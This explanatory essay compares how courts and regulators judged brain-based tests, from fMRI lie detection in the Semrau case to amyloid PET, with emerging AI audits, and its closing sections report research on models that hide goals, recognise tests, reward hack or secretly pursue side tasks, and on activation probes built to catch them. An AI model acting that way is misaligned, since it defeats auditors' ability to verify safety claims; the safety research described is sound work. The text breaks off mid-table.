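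Laken told the court about a couple who had come to him for a test of about twenty questions. The man failed, then confessed to lying on one question. Laken said this suggested that a single lie might be enough to fail a whole scan, but admitted he didn't know whether the man had lied more than once.

This was a serious weakness in a trial over dozens of separate bills. The jury, which never heard about the scans, convicted Semrau on three counts of healthcare fraud and acquitted him on nearly all the others. In his appeal, *United States v. Lorne Semrau*, Stranch (2012) observed that a finding of general truthfulness was fully consistent with that verdict. Laken had also accepted that a scan shows only what people believe as they answer, but the jury had to decide what Semrau intended when he sent the bills, six to eight years earlier.

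### What did "6%" mean?

In his report, Laken tried to explain away the failed scan. He wrote that a positive result, in a person claiming to be truthful, "is accurate only 6% of the time". This seems to mean that someone who fails the test has only a 6% chance of being a liar. Peter Imrey, a statistician who testified for the government, called this "mathematically, statistically and scientifically incorrect".

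The 6% was in fact a specificity. According to Laken, one 2009 study correctly identified truthful people only 6% of the time, so the test would classify about 19 in 20 honest people as liars. It isn't clear how this fits with the 33% that Kozel and colleagues published the same year. Pham's report links the 6% to Semrau's own score, so it may belong to a different cut-off. *More on Semrau*, a post on a forensic-science law blog, says the appeal ruling could have been clearer about which error rate applied to what.

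The chance that a flagged person is lying depends on the test's sensitivity and the base rate of lying, as well as on its specificity. Suppose that 100 liars and 100 honest people take the test and that it flags every liar. With a specificity of 6%, it also flags 94 of the honest people. Of the 194 people flagged, 100 are liars. That is 52%, barely above the 50% in the whole group, so failing the test is very weak evidence of lying.

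Laken described the final pass, by contrast, as "100% accurate in determining truthfulness from a truthful person". In the example, the six people who pass are all honest only because the test catches every liar. If it caught 90 out of 100 liars, the other ten would pass along with the six honest people, and a pass would slightly raise the probability that someone was lying. At a specificity of 6%, a pass is evidence of honesty only if the sensitivity is above 94%. Kozel and colleagues tested nine guilty volunteers, too few to establish this, since a test with a sensitivity of exactly 94% would catch all nine more than half the time.

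The published specificity of 33% is more favourable to Semrau. At that specificity, a pass counts in his favour if the sensitivity is above 67%, which the observed nine out of nine supports. But that sensitivity was measured only in healthy volunteers on whom the ring-and-watch test had worked.

### The Daubert factors

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an expert's testimony must come from reliable methods, reliably applied. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court made trial judges responsible for checking this. It suggested that they consider four factors:

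- whether the technique is testable and researchers have tested it;
- whether it has been through peer review and publication;
- its known or potential error rate, and the standards that control its use;
- whether scientists in the field generally accept it.

Pham found that fMRI lie detection satisfied the first two factors, at least in the laboratory. On the third, the error rate, Laken said that published rates existed and Imrey replied that they rested on "almost no data". Pham didn't have to settle this, because nobody knew the error rate outside the laboratory. The volunteers in Laken's studies were between 18 and 50 and typically stood to gain about $50 if their lie went undetected, while Semrau was 63 and facing prison. Pham also found no established standards for real cases, and thought that Laken had broken his own protocol by scanning Semrau a third time.

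fMRI lie detection also lacked general acceptance. Three of Laken's fellow researchers, two of them scientific advisers to Cephos, had written in 2008 that fMRI was "currently not ready to be used in real-world lie detection".

Pham gave a separate reason under Rule 403, which allows a judge to exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. Semrau had risked nothing by taking a private test. His credibility was central to the case, so scientific testimony supporting it might unduly sway the jury. The testimony would also give jurors little help, because the expert couldn't say whether any single answer was truthful.

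The trial judge followed Pham's recommendation, and a federal appeals court upheld the ruling in September 2012. Semrau had relied on a 1993 decision in which the same court admitted DNA evidence, then new, even though it counted the error rate against admission. Judge Stranch, writing for the appeals court, was not persuaded, and doubted whether anyone could measure the error rate of brain-based lie detection for real lies. Only Semrau knew whether he had lied, so nobody else could check which of his three scans was right.

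Both rulings left room for later evidence. Pham wrote that a better-developed test might be admissible even without a real-world error rate. Day on Torts' *Use of Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* quotes the appeals court's similar remark that advancing technology might one day lead to a different result. Stanford law professor Hank Greely, whose centre had given the prosecutor information before the hearing, thought the decision was right "at least based on what we know now".

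### A reason that accuracy cannot answer

Less than three weeks before Pham's report, a state judge in Brooklyn had refused to let Laken testify, on quite different grounds. The plaintiff, Cynette Wilson, said a temporary employment agency had stopped finding her work because she had complained of sexual harassment. Only one witness could testify to an agency employee's crucial remark, and Wilson wanted Laken to tell the jury that a scan showed the witness was telling the truth.

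New York courts use an older standard than Daubert, from *Frye v. United States* (1923), which admits new science only once the relevant field generally accepts it. *Frye* itself concerned a lie detector test based on blood pressure. New York also requires expert testimony to address something beyond an ordinary juror's understanding. Miller (2010), in *Wilson v Corestaff Servs. L.P*, held that jurors are able to decide whom to believe and that the decision belongs to them alone. That was enough to exclude the scan, but Miller added that scientists did not accept the method either.

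Miller refused to hold a hearing, and the case settled without an appeal, so the ruling carries little weight as precedent. But its main reason would exclude even a perfect lie detector, whereas more research might resolve Pham's objections about error rates and standards.

In August 2012, a judge in a Maryland murder trial also refused to admit fMRI lie detection evidence. According to the MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience's *fMRI and Lie Detection*, the judge applied the Frye standard and found that the technique had not achieved general acceptance.

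### Testing for memory of a crime

Two other tests used EEG to look for memories of a crime. The American researcher Lawrence Farwell promoted one of them, "brain fingerprinting", in which a suspect sees words or pictures, some of them details that only the culprit should know. A recognised item tends to produce a characteristic brain wave about a third of a second after it appears. Farwell's website advertised a record of 100% accuracy.

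Terry Harrington was serving a life sentence in Iowa for the 1977 murder of a retired police captain. Farwell tested him more than twenty years later and testified that Harrington's brain waves were consistent with his claim of innocence and his alibi. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a culprit could also fail to recognise a detail of the crime after so long, or might never have noticed it.

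A judge admitted the evidence in 2001 but denied Harrington a new trial. The ABA Journal's *Truth To Tell* reports that the judge thought the test would not have changed the original verdict. The Iowa Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Harrington v. State* (2003) because prosecutors had suppressed evidence helpful to the defence. The court mentioned Farwell's testimony only in a footnote and, as Langleben and Moriarty point out, did not rely on it. The case therefore gives little support to the claim that brain fingerprinting freed an innocent man.

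An EEG test helped convict Aditi Sharma, a business student, of poisoning her former fiancé with arsenic. A court in Pune, India, sentenced her to life imprisonment in June 2008. Investigators had given her the Brain Electrical Oscillations Signature test, developed by the Indian neuroscientist Champadi Raman Mukundan. Sharma sat silently in a cap of electrodes while an examiner read out statements about the crime, some in the first person, such as "I bought arsenic". The makers claimed that their software could distinguish remembering doing something from only having heard about it. The judge accepted the result as support for the other evidence.

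Later in 2008, a committee led by the director of India's National Institute of Mental Health and Neurosciences reviewed the method, called it unscientific and recommended against using it as evidence. A higher court then released Sharma on bail while she appealed.

In May 2010, in *Selvi v. State of Karnataka*, the Supreme Court of India ruled on brain-wave tests, polygraphs and "truth serum" interviews that investigators had imposed on suspects. The court held that compulsory testing violated the right against self-incrimination and the right to personal liberty. Suspects may still volunteer, with a lawyer's advice and after confirming their consent before a magistrate. Even then the result itself is inadmissible, because the person has no conscious control over the responses, but a court may admit other evidence that a voluntary test helps investigators find. The judges also doubted the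 science, but their constitutional objection, like Miller's objection in New York, would apply even to an accurate test.

### Could field trials supply the error rate?

Langleben and Moriarty, a psychiatrist and a law professor, agreed that fMRI lie detection was not ready for court. But they thought research could establish the missing error rate, and proposed publicly funded clinical trials like those for a new drug or medical device. Some trials would use the same staged lie with participants who differed in age, health or medication, while others would use similar participants and vary what they stood to gain or lose. Each trial might need only 30 to 100 people. To imitate real use, the trials would mix a few liars with many more honest participants.

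The whole programme would cost millions of dollars, though far less than an average late-stage drug trial. Langleben and Moriarty thought the start-ups too small to pay for it. They wanted to keep such research away from the firms and from agencies that might be biased, and noted that $5 million from the US defence budget had gone to a deception-detection centre in South Carolina without any peer-reviewed publication on lie detection that they could find. (Langleben's own university had licensed the technique, so he wasn't entirely a bystander either.)

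Langleben and Moriarty also argued that researchers could measure the error rate without first finding out how the brain lies, just as doctors prescribe antidepressants without knowing exactly how they work. They pointed out that jurors are poor judges of honesty, and that courts routinely admit fingerprint and handwriting comparisons, which rest on less research than fMRI lie detection does. But they didn't take this as a reason to lower the standard. They cited a study of 137 exonerated people that found flawed science in about 60% of their trials, and warned that such evidence is hard to remove once courts have admitted it.

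Kanwisher doubted that a realistic test was possible. It would need people accused of serious crimes, some guilty and some innocent, who believed that the scan could affect their case. The researchers would also have to learn eventually who had lied. Innocent and guilty suspects might also show similar brain activity, since both would be frightened.

The proposed trials could have shown whether the test works on a 63-year-old, on someone who takes medication or on someone who has already failed it once. Pham had said that researchers could surely study such questions. But researchers could not have threatened volunteers with prison, so a judge would still have had to decide how far the results applied to a defendant.

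There is little sign that anyone has run a programme on that scale. In 2016 the MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience reported that few studies had measured how often the method misses lies or flags true statements. A 2024 review, *Advanced neuroimaging and criminal interrogation in lie detection*, still discusses fMRI as a tool interrogators could use in special cases.

### What is in use now

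No American court is known to have relied on an fMRI lie detection test at trial. France passed a law in 2011 that banned commercial brain imaging but allowed it in expert evidence for the courts. In 2021, it excluded functional imaging from that exception. Indian investigators still use the brain-wave test on suspects who agree to it. In 2020, for example, the Central Bureau of Investigation gave it to four men accused in a rape and murder case in Hathras.

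American courts do hear brain-scan evidence for purposes other than lie detection. At a 2009 sentencing hearing in Illinois, a judge let an expert discuss fMRI scans of a murderer, Brian Dugan, to support a diagnosis of psychopathy, but did not let the jury see the images. Courts are often lenient about evidence that might spare a defendant from execution, and Langleben and Moriarty thought that judges might first accept fMRI lie detection in death-penalty sentencing hearings.

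The polygraph is still the lie detector in everyday use. It measures sweating, heart rate, blood pressure and breathing rather than brain activity. American courts generally exclude its results unless both sides have agreed to admit them. Japanese courts accept polygraph evidence, and police there mainly use a version that tests whether a suspect recognizes details of the crime. US government agencies give tens of thousands of polygraph tests a year, mostly to employees and job applicants. So few of these people are spies that most who fail are probably innocent.

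## Which brain tests reached clinical use, and what did they have?

The best-documented success is the amyloid scan for Alzheimer's disease. The FDA approved it in 2012, and it now helps doctors decide who should get a new kind of drug. Surgeons use fMRI to plan operations, and Japan's public health insurance pays for an optical test for depression. These successes let us check explanations for why other tests failed, since a supposed cause of failure should be missing from them.

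### Scans checked against autopsies

In Alzheimer's disease, a protein called amyloid-beta clumps into plaques in the brain. Pathologists have long looked for these plaques at autopsy to confirm the diagnosis. Positron emission tomography (PET) can detect them in a living person. A doctor injects a tracer, a molecule that sticks to the plaques and carries a radioactive atom, and the scanner locates the source of the radiation.

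Florbetapir, from Avid Radiopharmaceuticals, was the first such tracer on the market. Laboratory tests showed that it bound to amyloid in samples of human brain tissue, so researchers knew what the signal measured without comparing patients with healthy people.

To test the scans, Avid recruited people who were expected to die within months and agreed to a scan and an autopsy. In *Use of florbetapir-PET for imaging beta-amyloid pathology*, Clark, Schneider and colleagues (2011) reported that scan and autopsy agreed in 96% of the first 29 people. They also scanned 74 people aged 18 to 50, who were presumably free of plaques, and every scan was negative.

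This didn't satisfy the FDA's advisers, who voted 13 to 3 against approval in January 2011. *Committee Shoots Down Florbetapir, Raising Bar for Field at Large*, an article on the Alzheimer's research news site Alzforum, describes their objections. The readers had graded the autopsied patients' scans from 0 to 4, but a clinic would need a yes or a no, and readers had often disagreed in an earlier study that used yes-or-no readings. The scans also came mostly from young volunteers and dying patients, whose amyloid levels tended to be very low or very high. The people who would get the test in practice, such as a 70-year-old with mild memory problems, might well have levels in between. The advisers then voted unanimously to recommend approval if Avid could show that trained readers agreed on scans from more realistic patients.

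Clark, Pontecorvo and colleagues (2012), in *Cerebral PET with florbetapir compared with neuropathology at autopsy*, extended the study to 59 autopsies, this time with yes-or-no readings:

| Plaques at autopsy | Scan positive | Scan negative |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or frequent (39 people) | 36 | 3 |
| Few or none (20 people) | 0 | 20 |

The sensitivity was 92% and the specificity 100%. Avid paid for the study, and each scan was classified by the majority vote of five readers, which few clinics could match. In *Brain Amyloid Imaging* (2012), the FDA officials Yang, Rieves and Ganley report results for five new readers who separately assessed scans of the same 59 people. Their median sensitivity was 82%, equivalent to missing seven of the 39 people with plaques, and the least sensitive reader missed twelve. Specificity was still 95%. The new readers also agreed well on a wider group of 151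 people that included patients with mild impairment.

The evidence was limited because dying patients are unlike most people with memory problems, and because more than a fifth of the autopsies took place over a year after the scan, by which time the plaques might have changed. But a pathologist had examined all 59 brains, so anyone could count the scans' errors, which was impossible for Lorne Semrau's three lie-detection scans.

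### Did the scans help patients?

The FDA approved florbetapir for a narrow context of use, adults with cognitive impairment whose doctors were looking for the cause. A negative scan would make Alzheimer's less likely, but a positive one would not establish the diagnosis, because many older people with normal memory also have plaques. The FDA's guidance says that imaging information may sometimes "speak for itself", and the agency did not ask for evidence that the scans changed anyone's treatment or health.

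The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, requires a test to measure what it is meant to measure and to identify the disease, but treats both as steps towards clinical utility, which it judges by patients' health. A scan cost $3,000 to $6,000, according to Alzforum's *Insurance Coverage of AD Diagnostics*, and no drug could slow Alzheimer's. In January 2013, CMS's advisers rated their confidence that the scans improved health at 2.17 out of 5. Alzforum's *Not So Fast* quotes one adviser who feared that doctors would treat a positive scan as a diagnosis of Alzheimer's.

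Others disagreed about how much proof to demand. The consumer group Public Citizen urged CMS not to pay, in its *Letter to CMS Opposing Medicare Coverage for β-Amyloid PET Imaging in Dementia*. Imaging Technology News' *SNMMI, Alzheimer's Association Respond to CMS PET Coverage Decision* (2013) reports that the Alzheimer's Association and the main nuclear medicine society thought the evidence was already sufficient. They argued that scans would change how doctors managed patients and help families make decisions about care. CMS compromised in its September 2013 decision, *Beta Amyloid Positron Emission Tomography in Dementia and Neurodegenerative Disease*. Medicare would pay for one scan per patient, but only in approved studies of whether the scans helped.

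*Association of Amyloid Positron Emission Tomography With Subsequent Change in Clinical Management* (Rabinovici, Gatsonis and colleagues, 2019) describes IDEAS, the largest of these studies. Before each scan, a dementia specialist wrote down a diagnosis and the treatment the patient would get without it. About 90 days after the scan, the specialist recorded what had actually happened. Among 11,409 patients, the plan changed for 60.2% of those with mild cognitive impairment and 63.5% of those with dementia, about twice the researchers' 30% target. A change meant starting, stopping or adjusting a drug, or giving different advice about safety and planning. In a quarter of all patients, the specialist dropped a diagnosis of Alzheimer's.

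These figures probably overstate the scan's effect. IDEAS had no control group, and some plans would have changed within three months without it, although the doctors said the scan contributed substantially to 85% of the changes. The study also enrolled only patients whose doctors already expected the result to matter.

Changing a patient's care plan doesn't necessarily improve it, either. Among patients with mild impairment and a positive scan, the share taking the existing Alzheimer's drugs rose from 40% to 82%, but Rabinovici and colleagues acknowledge that evidence for using those drugs at this stage of the disease was lacking.

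The second part of IDEAS compared 12,684 scanned patients with the same number of similar people who had not had a scan. Over a year, 24.0% of the scanned patients and 25.1% of the others went into hospital, and 44.8% of each group visited an emergency department. The researchers had hoped for a reduction of at least 10% in both outcomes. Hospital visits are a crude measure, and a family may value a correct diagnosis even if it doesn't prevent any. Still, the scans had changed thousands of treatment plans with no clear effect on either outcome.

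### A drug made the scan more useful

In October 2023, CMS dropped both the study requirement and the limit of one scan, and left coverage to its regional contractors. Its main reason was the arrival of drugs that remove amyloid. In a trial of one of them, lecanemab, 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's received either the drug or a placebo for 18 months. Those on the drug worsened by 1.21 points on an 18-point scale, and those on the placebo by 1.66. The benefit was modest, and 2.8% of the people on the drug had brain swelling with symptoms. A scan can spare patients without plaques that risk, since the drug would have nothing to remove. A later scan can show when enough amyloid has gone for treatment to stop.

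The lecanemab trial, like the trial of the antidepressant liafensine, admitted only people with the biomarker, so it did not directly show that the drug fails in people without it. The drug's mechanism, though, gives good reason to expect that it would.

In 2025 the FDA widened the permitted uses of amyloid tracers, including florbetapir, sold as Amyvid (*FDA Expands Eli Lilly's Amyvid Label to Guide Alzheimer Treatment Decisions*, Pharmaceutical Executive, 2025). For a rival tracer, Vizamyl, the FDA also removed the warning against using a scan to diagnose Alzheimer's. According to the manufacturer's announcement on Business Wire, this followed new criteria from the Alzheimer's Association under which an abnormal scan is enough for a diagnosis. So the scan became a diagnostic test partly because experts redefined the disease. An abnormal scan still can't show that plaques caused a particular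 person's memory loss.

### Cheaper tests for the same plaques

In May 2025 the FDA cleared the first blood test for amyloid plaques, for people aged 55 and over with symptoms. It measures the ratio of two proteins, a form of tau called pTau217 and a form of amyloid-beta. Epocrates' *FDA greenlights first blood test to aid Alzheimer's diagnosis* (2025) gives the results for 499 people with cognitive impairment. PET or a spinal fluid test confirmed 91.7% of the positive results and 97.3% of the negative ones. These percentages exclude patients with indeterminate results, who made up as much as a fifth of the group. Those patients may still need a scan or a spinal tap. Google's monitoring arrangement similarly passes doubtful prompts to a second model.

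The FDA cleared a second blood test for Alzheimer's in October 2025, mainly for use in primary care (Rutgers Brain Health Institute, *FDA Clears Fourth New Blood Test to Diagnose Alzheimer's*, 2026). It cleared two more in August 2026, one of them for adults as young as 40 (Psychiatric News, *FDA Clears Two New Blood Tests to Detect Alzheimer's in Adults*, 2026).

Developers could validate the first blood test against scans instead of waiting for autopsies, because earlier researchers had already checked the scans against autopsy results. This saves years, but a blood test validated this way can repeat the scan's errors.

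### Mapping a brain before surgery

A surgeon removing a tumour or the tissue that causes epileptic seizures wants to spare the areas the patient needs for speech and movement. In the scanner, the patient alternates between rest and a task such as tapping fingers or thinking of words, and fMRI shows which areas respond. The surgeon can check this map during the operation by applying a small current to the exposed brain. If the patient stops speaking, that spot matters for speech. The check is necessary because an area can be active in a task without being essential to it.

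The same technology could not identify depression, where large differences between people obscure the signal. Those differences matter much less to the surgeon, who compares one patient's brain in two conditions.

Software that reads brain scans has also succeeded where the target is visible. *Challenges of implementing computer-aided diagnostic models for neuroimages in a clinical setting* (Leming, Bron and colleagues, 2023) describes a program at a Pennsylvania hospital group that checks CT scans for bleeding and moves suspicious ones up the queue. The median time to diagnosis fell from 512 minutes to 19. False alarms were tolerable because a radiologist read each scan anyway and could see whether there was blood.

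### An optical test for depression in Japan

Near-infrared spectroscopy (NIRS) shines light through the skull to measure blood oxygen near the brain's surface. In the Japanese test, the patient says as many words as possible that begin with given syllables, while sensors record the response at the front of the brain. A formula uses the size and timing of the response to distinguish major depression from bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, which can cause the same low mood. According to *Near-Infrared Spectroscopy in Schizophrenia*, early versions classified 69% to 81% of patients correctly, and Japan approved the method as an "advanced medical technology" in 2009.

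*Neuroimaging-aided differential diagnosis of the depressive state* (Takizawa et al., 2014) tested near-infrared spectroscopy at seven Japanese hospitals with 673 participants. The test correctly classified 74.6% of the patients with major depression and 85.5% of those with bipolar disorder or schizophrenia. Japan's national health insurance began to cover it the same year, as an aid to diagnosis.

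In some ways this was a better test than the scans that failed. It addressed a question psychiatrists face, and the answer could change treatment, because an antidepressant on its own can trigger mania in someone with bipolar disorder. But the test could only be judged against a psychiatrist's diagnosis, and when the two differ, there is no independent way to check which is right. Following patients for years would help, since some would eventually have a manic episode.

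Critics have pointed out that the results have not been replicated in varied clinical settings. Most of the research is Japanese, including 38 of the 51 studies that compared depressed and healthy people in a 2020 review, *Diagnostic and Predictive Applications of Functional Near-Infrared Spectroscopy for Major Depressive Disorder*. Most of the patients in those studies were taking medication, which might affect the signal. A year after the insurance coverage began, Tomioka, Yamagata and colleagues wrote in *A Longitudinal Functional Neuroimaging Study in Medication-Naïve Depression after Antidepressant Treatment* (2015) that it was still unclear whether the signal reflected a passing state or a lasting trait. If it reflects a passing state, the result could depend on how ill the patient is that day.

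### Causes of success, or only signs of it?

The tests compare as follows:

| Test | Physical target | Checked against | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amyloid PET | Plaques | Autopsy | Who gets an anti-amyloid drug |
| Alzheimer's blood test | Proteins linked to plaques | PET or spinal fluid | Whether a scan is needed |
| fMRI before surgery | Areas used in speech or movement | Electrical stimulation | Where to cut |
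| Japanese NIRS test | None established | Psychiatrist's diagnosis | Which disorder to treat |
| Hormone test for depression | Cortisol regulation, also abnormal in other illnesses | Psychiatrist's diagnosis | Unclear |
| EEG test for ADHD | None established | Clinician's diagnosis | Whether to diagnose ADHD, with no proven benefit |
| Brain scans for depression | None established | Psychiatrist's diagnosis | None so far |

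The successful tests also had a narrow context of use. The hormone test had one too, until clinics began using it for major depression in general.

These few tests were chosen after their outcomes were known, so they can't establish why some were adopted, but some comparisons are still informative. Amyloid PET was about as accurate in 2023 as in 2013, yet Medicare changed its policy once there was a treatment for the scan to guide. This is good evidence that guiding a useful decision helps a test get adopted. And since fMRI works before surgery, the scanner's crudeness can't fully explain its failure in depression.

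A test can have a physical target and reasonable accuracy and still see little clinical use. Leming and colleagues cite programs that distinguish Alzheimer's patients from healthy people on ordinary MRI scans, with an average accuracy of 83% even after reviewers excluded studies with detectable flaws. Doctors rarely use these programs, partly because they usually need to know which dementia a patient has. A test can also be adopted without an independent reference standard, as the Japanese test was. A reference standard lets people find out whether a test is accurate but doesn't make it accurate, and an insurer can pay for a test without knowing its accuracy.

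The shared features may also have a common cause. Alois Alzheimer described the plaques in 1907, about a century before anyone could scan for them. Because the plaques were already known, chemists could design a tracer to bind them, pathologists could count them and drug companies could target them. If the tests succeeded mainly because of that knowledge, psychiatry can't repeat their success just by designing better trials.

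Researchers can check some tests without knowing the underlying biology, such as a forecast of relapse, where they can wait to see who relapses. Similarly, people can check a monitor for cyberattack requests by reading the requests, but they have no comparable way to check a monitor for deception.

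## What would activation monitors be used for in audits, and how well do they work?

An AI audit is an independent check of what a company claims about the safety of its models. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that AI companies face less outside scrutiny than food suppliers or makers of consumer products, and they want auditors to see confidential information, including model internals. An auditor could use an activation monitor like a lie detector, asking a model about its goals and scoring its activations as it answers. An auditor could also run a monitor during the model's ordinary work to look for sabotage.

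### Why a clean test record may prove little

Auditors today mostly test behaviour by giving a model tasks and opportunities to misbehave, then reading what it writes. This is a good way to find out what a model can do, but a poor way to show that it has no hidden goal. A model that hides a goal whenever it suspects a test can produce the same outputs as a model without one.

Suppose 10 of 100 models have a hidden goal, and testing exposes nine of them. Of the 91 models that pass, one has a hidden goal, so passing lowers the risk from 10% to about 1%. If testing exposed none of them, all 100 models would pass and the risk would stay at 10%. How much passing lowers the risk therefore depends on the tests' sensitivity to hidden goals, which nobody knows for models that hide their goals well.

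A model has to recognise tests in order to misbehave only outside them. *The Open-Box Fallacy*, an anonymous 2026 position paper, cites a study in which the 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for humans. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists models' ability to recognise tests among its reasons for not relying on tests of a finished model. Another reason is that a model can do harm inside the company developing it long before release.

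### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that governments increasingly require evidence that current tests can't supply. They use a scale of access that starts with watching a model's behaviour and reading the company's documents. Higher levels add activations and other internal data, then the full model and its training data, and the top level is state inspection. For each of 21 laws, codes and guidelines, they compare the access needed to check the safety claims with the access outside evaluators routinely get. They find a shortfall, which they call the audit gap, in all 21.

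California's SB 53, passed in 2025, is one of their main examples. As they describe it, developers of the most advanced models must publish a report on how they assess catastrophic risks, and must report critical incidents within 15 days. The company writes the report itself, and no outside auditor has to examine the model or its activations before launch. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required a third-party check, but the governor vetoed it.

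The EU's Code of Practice helps companies comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Seth and Sankarapu classify it as accepting behavioural evidence. They checked their account of SB 53 against the law's text but relied on secondary sources for the Code, so their account of the Code is less certain.

The size of the gap also depends on how one reads SB 53, which doesn't explicitly require proof that a model has no hidden goal. Seth and Sankarapu infer that a report on catastrophic risk means little without such proof. They accept that a company can comply fully while making safety claims that are impossible to check, and they call such claims "fragile" rather than false.

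Seth and Sankarapu question whether behavioural tests can put useful limits on AI risk, as tests do in aviation. They argue that engineers know fairly well how aircraft fail and that physics limits the conditions an aircraft will meet, while nobody has comparable knowledge of advanced AI. Another option is to restrict a model so tightly that it could do little harm even with a hidden goal. They see this as complementary, because it limits the damage without showing whether the goal exists.

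The objection they take most seriously is that probes could produce a new kind of fragile claim, because an independent laboratory might reproduce a probe's result exactly even if the probe was responding to the wrong thing. In response, they propose combining probes with other internal evidence in a voluntary pilot. They would substantially revise their position if internal evidence were no better than well-designed behavioural tests at identifying misaligned models.

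### The open-box fallacy

*The Open-Box Fallacy* accepts that internal evidence can reveal failures that tests miss, but objects to making that evidence the deciding condition for using an AI system. A hospital couldn't tell from a full explanation of how a model works whether the model is safe for a particular group of patients, or who will answer for its mistakes.

One of its arguments is that ability varies unpredictably between similar tasks. In a field experiment, AI helped consultants with many kinds of work. But on one complex task beyond its abilities, those who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution. The paper therefore proposes to authorise one use at a time, much as the FDA approved the amyloid scan for a narrow context of use. Each use would have to meet six conditions:

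- a defined domain;
- independent checks on the outputs;
- monitoring after release;
- a named party who is responsible;
- a way for affected people to appeal;
- a procedure for withdrawing permission.

Each condition scores 1 if the use meets it and 0 if not. The overall score is the lowest of the six, so a use that fails any one condition scores 0.

The paper compares this with how societies license surgeons. Hospitals look at a surgeon's training and results, patients can sue, and a licensing board can end a career. None of this requires a theory of the surgeon's brain. The comparison is persuasive for ordinary errors, which show up in patients' outcomes, but less so for a model that misbehaves only when it predicts that nobody will notice, because there may be no bad outcomes to count until a serious one.

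The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. A probe gives a score, not an explanation, and people can judge it by its track record, as Langleben and Moriarty proposed for fMRI lie detection. A well-tested probe could also help meet the condition of monitoring after release. *The Open-Box Fallacy* cites a clinical study that found a gap of 53 percentage points between detecting hazards in a model's internals and the model's output. The paper warns that internal knowledge may not lead to safe action. The gap could be useful for a monitor, though, which might catch hazards that the model's answer leaves out.

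### Probes already in use

Google uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In their review of earlier work, Hollinsworth and colleagues mention a production system that Anthropic researchers built to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The system uses probes, combines activations from several layers, and scores text as it arrives.

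Both systems detect misuse by the user, which is far easier to confirm than deception by the model. An auditor can therefore learn little from their record about how well a probe would detect lies.

Probes for model misbehaviour are at an earlier stage. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire sells tools for examining model internals, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

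### What can outside evaluators see?

Until recently, the most revealing material outside evaluators received was usually text. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes its own pilot in the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

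In October 2026, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a METR team (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR staff can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to a Japanese news report (春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, 2026). That probably lets them examine activations. But Seth and Sankarapu describe METR's usual evidence as behavioural, mostly tests of how long a task a model can complete.

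Readers of an audit may see much less than the auditors did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was free to disclose the redactions and publish its main conclusions. An audit based on a probe could have the same problem, because outsiders can't repeat the analysis without the model.

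In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* add details of their own projects:

| Assessor | What it examines | Main access | Are internals listed? |
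|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Models at several stages of training, training data, monitoring systems | No |
| Goodfire | Problems that arise during training | Model internals | Yes |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples from the model, transcripts, monitoring records | No |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, with raw chains of thought | No |

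Some of these arrangements might allow more access than the table suggests. Someone who can run a saved copy of a model on their own terms can record its activations instead of seeing only the text it returns to prompts. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It may ask for more access, and it will publicly report which requests OpenAI refused.

Goodfire is the clearest example of an assessor with access to model internals, but the main readers of its findings will be OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. Goodfire may well improve OpenAI's models, and it plans to publish what it learns, but mainly helping a developer isn't quite the same job as auditing it.

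### How well do probes detect deception?

In an early study, *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained simple probes and tested them on scenarios in which a language model deceived people, for example by concealing insider trading. Seth and Sankarapu report that the probes had an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999 and caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses at a false-positive rate of 1%. That false-positive rate was measured on ordinary chats unrelated to deception, so honest conversations about insider trading might well have triggered false alarms more often.

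Hollinsworth and colleagues published a much larger test in October 2026. They assembled 163,016 transcripts, each labelled by whether the model contradicted something established earlier in the conversation, and used up to 152,980 of them to train probes. They then tested the probes on AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Each agent had an ordinary task, and in some runs it was also instructed to complete a hidden side task that the user hadn't requested. A separate language model judged which steps served the side task.

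The probes work by a kind of interrogation. After each step, the researchers add a question to the transcript, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They write in the answer "No." and record the probe's score, then do the same with "Yes." The monitor's score is the difference:

c = f("No.") − f("Yes.")

where f is the probe's estimate, from 0 to 1, that the answer is a knowing falsehood. If the agent has begun the side task, "No." is the lie, so c should be high. Suppose the probe gives 0.9 for "No." and 0.2 for "Yes.", so that c is 0.7. On a harmless step it might give 0.5 for both answers, so that c is zero. The subtraction removes anything in the situation that raises both scores equally, such as a suspicious-sounding topic.

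The competitors were language models that read the agent's actions and the results, but not its reasoning or its system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation). The AUROCs were close in both test collections:

| Test collection | Best probe | Best action-only text monitor |
|---|---|---|
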